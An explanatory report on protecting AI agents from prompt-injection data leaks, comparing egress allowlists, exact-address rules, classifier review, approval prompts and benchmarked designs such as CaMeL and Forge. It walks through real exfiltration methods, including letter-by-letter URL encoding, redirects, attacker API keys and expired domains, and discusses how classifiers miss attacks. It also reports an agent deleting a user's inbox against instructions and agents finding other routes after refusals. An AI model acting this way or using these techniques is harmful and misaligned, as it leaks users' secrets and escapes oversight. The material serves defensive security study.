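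By September 2025, ChatGPT refused to add text to a web address, but it would open one exactly as it appeared in an email. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how an attacker could exploit this. The email contained an address for each letter and digit, and hidden instructions made ChatGPT spell out private data by opening the matching addresses in order. The rule didn't block this because ChatGPT left each address unchanged. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

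The crawler rule makes this harder, because the attacker first has to get the addresses into OpenAI's index. But Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, as it stood before July 2026, says that Claude may fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation. The address can come from a user's message, a tool that the developer runs, or an earlier search or fetch. Claude can't open an address it has composed itself or one it has produced by running code on Anthropic's servers.

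Willison was disappointed by this rule because he had hoped for one that admitted only addresses from the user's own prompts. This one also admits addresses from other sources, such as the results of the developer's tools, which can contain a stranger's text. If one of those tools reads Ana's mailbox, a link in any stranger's email counts as an address from the conversation.

Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack exploited the permission to open links found in fetched pages. His site showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a user who opened the same page in a browser would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic removed the permission in July 2026. According to Willison, the company said it had already found the problem internally.

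This change makes ordinary research harder, because research often involves following links. Ana's assistant could no longer go from a price page to the supplier's bulk prices unless a search returned that second page or Ana pasted its address. The assistant could still open search results, so an attacker with many pages in those results might still get it to leak data through its choice of which page to open. Getting many pages into the results would be much harder than putting many links on one page.

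### Lists of permitted domains

The most familiar form of egress control is an allowlist of domains (the parts of addresses that name sites). Several components can enforce the allowlist, and they differ in how much of each request they can inspect.

The simplest place to restrict outbound traffic is the name lookup, where a name server can refuse to give the address of any site that isn't on a list of allowed sites. The server can check only the site's name, though, and a program that already has the numerical address can skip the lookup and connect directly unless a firewall blocks the connection.

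A proxy receives all the agent's traffic and forwards only what an allowlist permits. Most traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read little more than the site's name. To check the full address or the account in use, it has to decrypt the request. Pluto Security (2026) found that Anthropic's cloud service for hosted agents uses a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic as part of three layers of control.

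A content-security policy covers the images in an answer, which neither of these does because the user's browser requests them. The web application sends the browser this policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other material. Microsoft used one in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading images from arbitrary sites, after Rehberger had reported the leak there too.

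The agent's own tools can also enforce a list of allowed domains. Codex's network settings let a developer choose which domains and types of web request to allow. Allowing only requests that fetch pages would block ordinary uploads, but an agent could still leak data by including it in the address it fetches. Anthropic lets developers restrict its fetch tool to named domains or to part of a site. Each entry also covers the site's subdomains, which may belong to different customers on a hosting service. Anthropic warns that a domain name containing a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to a familiar one, so someone checking the list by eye may approve the wrong site.

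A domain list fails for Ana even if the attacker doesn't try to bypass it, because the third supplier's site has to be on the list and the attacker can read that site's logs. The list does keep the offer from servers that aren't on it, which would help if the hidden notice pointed to one of them.

A list of permitted sites can also let data leak when none of those sites is hostile. The simplest cause is a redirect, where a permitted site forwards the visitor to another one. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier check always accepted addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward the visitor to the result's site. Anyone whose site appeared in Bing could therefore obtain a link that ChatGPT accepted but that led to their own server.

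Tenable, a security company, reported this in December 2024 and was still asking for an update in March 2025. In July, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI said it had improved the check. The general fix is to check the address of each redirect before following it. A designer can also refuse all redirects, but this would break many legitimate links.

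In January 2026, Claude Cowork leaked a file through Anthropic's own API, without a redirect. The virtual machine blocked almost every domain but had to permit that API because the product can't work without it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how hidden text in a Word document made the agent upload a loan estimate there with the attacker's API key, without needing approval. The file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. Rehberger had found the same route in Claude's code environment earlier and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. PromptArmor says that Anthropic had acknowledged his report but had not fixed the problem.

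Anthropic fixed this by checking the account as well as the destination. A proxy inside the virtual machine now reads requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the session's token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy has to be in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers.

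After this case, Anthropic began to treat each entry on its list as a "capability grant" rather than as a filter on destinations. Permitting a domain permits everything that anyone can do there. Willison reported another example in January 2026, in which the email program Superhuman let answers load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms also runs on that domain, and a form can store data sent in an ordinary page request. In June, Cybersecurity Help's *Permissive List of Allowed Inputs in Claude Code* (2026) recorded a similar flaw in Claude Code, whose fetch tool had pre-approved parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

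The default list of allowed sites in Google's Antigravity included Webhook.site, which programmers use for testing. Anyone can create an address there and see the requests sent to it. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed that hidden text in an online guide could make Antigravity's browser agent open such an address with the user's passwords and code attached. The list would not have protected users from this attack.

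The fix is to delete the entry and check any default list for sites whose visitors can read other visitors' data. PromptArmor didn't report the flaw privately, because Google had already indicated that it knew about such risks. Google responded to those risks with a warning when users first opened the program. PromptArmor thought it very unlikely that users would review every action, since Antigravity encourages them to run several agents in the background.

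In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed a different problem in Salesforce's Agentforce, under the name ForcedLeak. An attacker could put instructions in the public form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent put other customers' email addresses into an image's URL. A content-security policy should have stopped the browser from loading the image, but it still allowed a domain that Salesforce had let expire (Willison, 2025). Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the data.

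Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected the list. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it also added a second check that stops its agents from producing links to sites outside a list of trusted addresses. According to Nudge Security's timeline, that repair came on 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report on 28 July. A company can avoid the problem by removing a domain from all its lists before giving it up, and by checking regularly that it still owns the domains that remain on them.

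The filter itself can also have faults. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that researchers found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let agents send data to destinations outside its approved list. Anthropic's virtual machines and other long-established components held up, but the proxy it had written itself failed, which suggests looking for such faults in custom-built components.

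Shortening the list of allowed domains leaves fewer of these holes but obstructs more work. OpenAI gives this obstruction as a second reason for not relying on domains, since people visit far more sites than anyone can list and frequent warnings teach them to click without reading. Open access requires no list or warnings, but any protection then has to come from examining the requests themselves, as FLOWSH's proxy does using labels.

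### How much can still leak

An exact-address rule stops the model from writing private data into an address, but the agent still chooses which address to open. Information theory gives the size of this remaining leak. Suppose an attacker can read the logs for N permitted addresses. One request tells the attacker which of the N the agent chose, and that carries log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the agent may repeat addresses and the attacker sees the order, k requests carry

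k × log₂ N bits

not counting anything the attacker can learn from their number or timing.

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request carries log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits. Ana's offer is a whole number below 100,000, so it takes log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits to identify. Three requests carry 15.5 bits, which is slightly too few, and four carry 20.7. Spelling out 48200 digit by digit takes five requests, but four are enough if the model first converts the figure into a code that uses all 36 symbols.

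The number of bits each request can carry grows with the logarithm of the number of available addresses, so adding many addresses gives the attacker only a few more bits per request. A site with 4,096 indexed pages has over a hundred times as many as one with 36, but each request carries 12 bits instead of 5.17. An address that the model composes freely might hold 200 letters and digits, or about 1,000 bits.

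| What the attacker wants | Bits | Requests with free addresses | Requests with 4,096 fixed addresses | Requests with 36 fixed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's offer | 16.6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A random 128-bit access key | 128 | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| A document of 20,000 letters and digits | about 103,000 | 100 | about 8,600 | 20,000 |

The exact-address rule therefore protects the document much better than the offer. An agent would need 20,000 requests to one site to leak the document, and somebody would notice or the session would end before it finished. It could leak the offer in four requests, which would look like ordinary browsing.

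A limit on the number of requests has the same weakness. Anthropic's fetch tool supports such a limit but applies none by default. Ana's task needs three fetches, so a designer might allow exactly three. If a hostile page directed all three, the attacker could distinguish 36³ = 46,656 cases, which would narrow the offer to two or three possible values.

Rehberger suggests either blocking an agent's repeat visits to an address within a session or answering them from a stored copy. If the designer also hides the order of the requests, for example by sending them in a shuffled batch, the attacker learns only which of the 36 addresses the agent opened. There are 2³⁶ possible combinations, so a session leaks at most 36 bits, however long it lasts.

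This defeats the simple attack on Ana. If the model spells out 48200, the attacker sees visits to the addresses for 0, 2, 4 and 8, but not their order or which digit occurred twice, which leaves 180 possible five-digit numbers. But 36 bits is still more than twice what is needed to encode the offer. An attacker who planned for the rule could assign each address to one binary digit of the number. Seventeen addresses would be enough, and the agent could reveal 48200 by opening only seven of them.

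That limit depends on hiding the order of the requests. A server's log normally records the time of each request, so an agent that opens pages one by one reveals their sequence. If the order is visible, an agent that can open each of 36 addresses once can send up to about 140 bits, enough for the access key in the table. Radware's attack could also recover the order when the log didn't show it, by using a separate address for each character in each position, such as one for a 4 in first place and another for a 4 in second. A five-digit number takes 50 addresses this way, and the agent never has to repeat one.

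The limit also rises with the number of addresses. If the attacker has 4,096 pages in the index, the same rule allows a leak of up to 4,096 bits per session. That is just under 800 characters, or about 4 per cent of the document, but it is enough for many access keys. The limit resets with each new session.

Cached pages close this route completely, because the attacker receives no requests to count. If the main worry is that someone will copy long documents in bulk, exact addresses and a limit on requests may be enough. But long documents often contain short secrets, such as a price, a password or a diagnosis, and an attacker can ask for just those. To protect a short secret, the agent should have only cached pages while the secret is in its context, or finish its live browsing before it reads the secret.

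## Can instructions, classifiers or human approval replace limits on access?

Every fixed limit takes something away from Ana, such as access to today's prices or a supplier's page of bulk prices. She would lose less if the assistant kept its access and each action were judged as it came up. The model could judge its own actions, under an instruction to keep the offer confidential. A second model could review each tool call, or Ana could approve the calls one by one. Coding agents already use all three methods.

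### The case for relying on judgement

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than the older models tested in most published experiments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios containing hostile text designed to make an agent do harm, such as leaking data or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. They tested Claude Code with and without auto mode, in which a classifier model decides whether to allow or block the agent's actions in place of the user. They also tested OpenAI's Codex with and without its equivalent, Auto-review.

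| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without automatic review | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, leaving only 0.09 per cent for the classifier to block. Automatic review made a much bigger difference to Codex. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards. The figures also exclude safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, because the testers used their own software to connect both agents to a browser. The Decoder reports a similar result for Opus 5 from Anthropic's own documentation, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios when auto mode was on.

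A model can also apply rules that a simple permission system can't express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code in plain English. One example is "never commit secrets", which forbids saving passwords and keys into a project's shared history. A reviewing model can try to find secrets in the content, which a permission rule that blocks commands or files by name doesn't inspect.

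Strict limits can also make people less safe if people respond by switching the limits off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some OpenAI staff using Codex allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost anything. With Auto-review, the agent works in a sandbox and a second model judges any request to go beyond it. Of 10,000 typical actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. It refused seven, and the agent found another way in four of those cases, so a person had to step in only three times. Even an imperfect reviewer may well protect people better than a strict limit they have disabled, provided they leave the reviewer on.

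This argument should get stronger as models improve. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a human agent in the same job.

### How people answer permission prompts

In one study, a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

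The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for auto mode's classifier stayed flat. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused only six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' review of every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than Ana would be with her offer. But people don't seem much more careful in real use. Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they do read some requests, although they may reject a plan just because they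 want the work done differently.

Many users skip some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

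In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a one-line command like this. Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent that has all three of the properties it lists, but a stream of these prompts would provide very little supervision.

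Designers also shouldn't take a long run of approvals as a sign that the user wants to give the agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still within the boundary.

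### What auto mode sees and blocks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defence. A detector scans tool results for injected instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results. A classifier reviews the agent's actions before they run. File reads and edits to the project's own files mostly skip this review, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go through it.

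The classifier works in two stages to save time and money, starting with a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons about the same material more carefully and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent.

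The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes tool results so that hostile text in them can't influence the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because a misled agent might argue persuasively that an action is safe. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, and the agent tries to follow them, the classifier receives the agent's tool call but not the file's text.

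By default, the classifier trusts the project folder and the online repositories already connected to it. Anthropic lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks, including sending sensitive data to outside servers, running freshly downloaded code, deleting cloud storage in bulk and changing who has access to a project. The classifier permits read-only web requests. After a refusal, the agent gets a reason and can try another approach, but three refusals in a row or 20 in a session bring back the manual prompts.

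This design could miss Ana's leak. If a similar classifier reviewed her assistant's calls, it would receive her request to compare prices, followed by a fetch from a supplier's site with `48200` at the end of the address. The figure came from her mailbox, but the classifier isn't shown tool results, so it couldn't identify the number as the confidential offer. It might flag the unexplained address, or it might treat the number as a product code. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance to keep hostile text away from the classifier. A label attached to the figure in the mailbox would follow it into the address.

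Early in 2026, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

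Anthropic then had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether code was going to a public or private destination. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Apollo wrote these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7 per cent isn't the miss rate in ordinary work.

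*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an independent test, reported worse results. It gave the reviewers in three coding agents recorded actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Claude Code's reviewer missed 67 per cent of them, Codex's 92 per cent and Qwen Code's 80 per cent. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorised reduced these rates to 8 per cent, between 20 and 26 per cent, and 20 per cent respectively. The samples were small, with only 24 such actions for Claude Code.

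Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model, Opus 5.5, refused to answer and the product blocks any action without a verdict. So the clear gain came from writing down what the agent may do. Ordinary code can then enforce some of these limits too, such as the list of permitted recipients.

### Telling the model to keep a secret

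An instruction is the easiest safeguard to add, but an agent can fail to follow it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the protection can be lost when the program shortens a long session. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule, which the program itself enforces.

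Even when an instruction stays in place, its effect depends heavily on its wording. In August 2026, *The Framing Gap* tested confidentiality rules on GPT-4o, now an old model, which held an invented secret and had to summarise a web page. Openly worded attacks never worked. When the page presented the secret as a required part of a routine request, the model leaked it in 31.9 per cent of trials with an ordinary rule against disclosure and 38.1 per cent with no confidentiality rule, so the ordinary rule made little difference.

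The researchers then wrote a broader rule, which listed ways of leaking the secret and forbade sending it "in any form". The secret didn't leak in any of the 120 trials. When they removed the catch-all phrase but kept the list, the leak rate rose to 48.8 per cent. The rule's success therefore depended on a few words, though the result doesn't show that the narrower rule was worse than the original one, because results for an identical set-up could differ by several points between runs. A designer who writes such a rule for Ana's offer can't know which wording will prevent a leak when the agent reads the next page.

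A separate model that looked only for instructions to reveal or transmit a secret flagged all 80 hostile pages it received. This is some support for automatic review, although the model's prompt described this kind of attack. The same kind of page also failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, but the researchers couldn't tell which of the product's safeguards was responsible.

### What a fixed test leaves out

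Testing a system against a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. On GPT-4o, a single wording of one trick succeeded about half the time on average. An attacker who tried three wordings and kept the best would have succeeded about 96 per cent of the time.

The zero in 720 therefore needs careful reading. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts would be

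(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true attack success rate were about 0.4 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes in 720 runs, so the test can't comfortably rule out a rate that high. The ten runs of each scenario aren't independent, though, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4 per cent. Both calculations assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Those attacks had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and nobody adapted them to the three models that scored zero. In August 2026, Rehberger reported successes against auto mode outside that set, though not by prompt injection in the classic sense.

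Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, rising to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards on. Newer models do much better. The Decoder gives a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts against Opus 5 in a general test, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. But even at a low success rate, an attacker could still succeed by emailing the same hostile text to thousands of people.

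A rule that permits email only to Ben gives the same result on every attempt. Fixed limits can still fail, for example when an expired domain is left on an allowlist or a proxy is faulty, but an engineer can usually find the cause and remove it. Trębacz and colleagues also fix the weaknesses that testers find in Auto-review, but they don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

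### How far Anthropic and Willison disagree

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cat Wu, who works on the product at Anthropic, as saying of auto mode that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." Anthropic's documentation is more cautious, warning that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommending that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study with 1,053 testers compared auto mode with people clicking through prompts, not with a sandbox or an allowlist. Claude Code can use a sandbox and auto mode together.

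After its phishing exercise showed the limits of a model's judgement, Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment could have helped. Similarly, OpenAI uses Auto-review when its own staff use Codex, but it also writes that it does not run Codex "with open-ended outbound access".

Willison accepts that Claude Code's auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. He objects that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he worries more about deliberate attacks than about accidents. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he agrees with Rehberger that an agent at risk of attack is safe only in a sandbox, with restricted outbound traffic and no access to passwords or keys.

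Both sides want to keep fixed limits. They differ mainly over how much an agent can safely access when a good classifier checks its actions. The tests give good reason to replace routine approval prompts with automatic review, but much less reason to give Ana's assistant access to the mailbox and the web at the same time, since a single request that the classifier missed would give away the whole offer. A classifier is more useful for actions that no one can define narrowly in advance, such as a coding agent's shell commands, and a sandbox still limits the damage when the classifier makes a mistake.

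### When approval helps

People can still help when a rule can't settle the question. Only Ana knows whether she wants a supplier to learn what the others have offered. But asking her less often may not be enough.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group reviewed each action and approved or refused it. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that reviewed every action.

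That comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action got no prompt about it. But the group with rules also blocked fewer excessive actions overall. It had chosen "ask" for 81 per cent of its rules, leaving most decisions for later. Each prompt described the action plainly, including any data, recipient or amount, so clear wording wasn't enough either. Because an "ask" rule covered every message or every purchase, getting a prompt was no sign that anything was wrong.

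Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a prompt should contain. In their main example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive summary totals only. Hostile text gets the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of where the contents came from. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

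| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

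Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best format, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

They might do worse at work, where far fewer than half of the requests would be hostile. If almost every prompt is a false alarm, people learn to approve without reading, even when prompts are rare. The monitor should therefore ask for approval only when it finds a real conflict between an action and a rule, and decide the clear cases itself. In a separate test with two small models, Hossain and colleagues had their monitor block conflicting actions without asking anyone. The number of runs with harmful actions fell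 from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

Labels make such conflicts easier to find, which is how FLOWSH reduced the number of approval requests. ChatGPT's warning about unfamiliar links follows a similar idea: according to OpenAI, it shows the user the information that would go to the third party. For Ana, a good request might look like this:

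```
Your assistant wants to open a page on the third supplier's site.

The address contains:   48200
This comes from:        the confidential offer in your mailbox
Your rule:              only you and Ben may see this offer
Who would receive it:   the third supplier
Can you undo this?      No

[Refuse]    [Allow this once]
```

Ordinary code should fill in these lines from the tool call and the labels, because an attacker could make the agent describe the same request as a routine price check. The line about undoing follows *Let the Agent Do It?*, which suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. The form has no "always allow" button, because one click would give the supplier standing permission to receive the offer. If Ana refuses, the assistant can still fetch the ordinary price page and finish the comparison.

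## How much protection do these designs give in tests, and what do they cost?

Fixed access limits stop attacks but also block some legitimate work. Researchers have measured both effects for CaMeL, FIDES, Progent, PACT and a newer monitor called Forge. Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a shared set of tasks and attacks.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated workplaces: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools and invented data. The 97 user tasks include paying a bill described in a file and booking a hotel. Each workplace also has several injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page.

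AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, which gave 629 pairs in the first version and 949 in a later one. It also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can carry it out at all (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

Ordinary code judges each run by reading the agent's answer and comparing the workplace before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that misled the agent might mislead the judge too. The code produces three figures:

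```
utility               = user tasks completed / user tasks, with no attack
utility under attack  = pairs with the user's task completed and no harmful side effect / all pairs
attack success rate   = pairs with the attacker's goal met / all pairs
```

Suppose a small test has 10 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which make 50 pairs. Three agents might score as follows:

| Agent | Utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
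|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8 of 10 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| With a policy monitor | 6 of 10 (60%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Refuses every request | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

An agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure but useless. An incompetent agent also looks secure, because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. This is part of the reason more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests.

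### The designs side by side

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes Forge, a policy monitor that records which messages and tool results could have influenced each tool call. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logical query language that can follow an influence through any number of steps. One example rule blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data.

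Forge's provenance policy for AgentDojo is more permissive. The destination of a message must come from the user's request or a trusted record, and the user must have asked for that kind of action. The action must also affect the right object. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, Forge identifies that file from the file listing and blocks the deletion of any other. In Ana's case, the policy should block the address ending in `offer=48200`, which she never supplied and which contains data from the session.

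Palumbo and colleagues compared this provenance policy with the label rules from FIDES. In both cases they kept AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With that defence alone, the agent completed 83.7 per cent of tasks and 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding the provenance policy reduced these figures to 62.5 and 0.9 per cent, and adding the FIDES policy reduced them to 33.2 and 0.6 per cent. The provenance policy reduced utility by less when an attack was present. Utility under attack was 63.8 per cent with the policy and 72.5 per cent without it, because injections also stop a less protected agent from completing some tasks.

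The main figures for Progent come from *AutoDojo* by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026). They tested ten defences against injections that a second model rewrites several times, based only on which attempts succeed. The table also includes results from Fan and colleagues, who built PACT and also ran CaMeL, and from Kolluri and colleagues, who reran FIDES. The tests all date from 2026 but use older models.

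| Design | Tested by | Model | Utility with the design / without | Attack success with the design / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Fan and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 30.9% / 59.8% | 0% / 11.1% |
| PACT | Fan and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 46.4% / 59.8% | 0% / 11.1% |
| Progent | Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | At most 7 points lost | 7.7% / 52.4% |
| FIDES | Kolluri and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | 50.3% / 72.2% | 0% by design, not measured |
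| FIDES | Kolluri and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | 57.1% / 72.3% | 0% by design, not measured |
| FIDES policy in Forge | Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | 33.2% / 83.7% | 0.6% / 14.1% |
| Provenance policy in Forge | Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | 62.5% / 83.7% | 0.9% / 14.1% |

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on five models. On the three strongest, it stopped every attack and completed 38.1 to 46.4 per cent of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security.

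The results on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are mainly of historical interest, and few tests have been rerun on models from 2026. Ma and colleagues included GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash among their five models. They judged CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but those models resisted nearly every attack even without it.

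Tests on such resistant models can show how much a defence hinders the agent, but little about how much protection it adds. In Ma and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence. DRIFT, a defence that restricts the agent to tool calls derived from the user's request, still reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent.

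### Why the figures do not form a ranking

Progent's 7.7 per cent attack success rate can't be compared directly with PACT's zero, because it comes from a much harder test. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 52.4 per cent of attacks succeeded in Ma and colleagues' test, which produced the Progent figure, compared with 11.1 per cent in Fan and colleagues' test, which produced the PACT figure.

Fan and colleagues also scored security on only 27 attacks, of which the undefended agents already stopped 24 to 26. On GPT-4o-mini, PACT stopped all 27, three more than the undefended agent. If 10 per cent of attacks truly succeeded against PACT, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance (0.9²⁷) of stopping all 27. For the two weaker models, their paper gives PACT's security as 96.3 per cent in the text but 100 per cent in the results table.

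Different groups also test different versions of the same design. On GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.3 per cent of tasks in Kolluri and colleagues' test, but an agent using the FIDES policy completed only 33.2 per cent in the Forge tests. The score was probably lower because Palumbo and colleagues ran the FIDES rules on AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which lacks the FIDES planner that hides untrusted text in variables. Kolluri and colleagues tested a similar agent, with labels but no variables, and it completed 38.4 per cent. Forge's lead over the FIDES policy, 62.5 to 33.2 per cent, therefore shows the advantage of judging each argument rather than the whole context, but it does not show that Forge would beat the complete FIDES system by that much.

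The designs also differ in who writes the rules. Palumbo and colleagues wrote Forge's provenance policy by hand, and some of its rules, like the one about the largest file, fit AgentDojo's tasks closely, so the policy might well do worse on tasks they hadn't seen. PACT generated its 74 tool contracts automatically, and Progent has a model draft the rules for each request. These two designs therefore suffer from mistakes that a careful person might have avoided, but they need less work from the designer.

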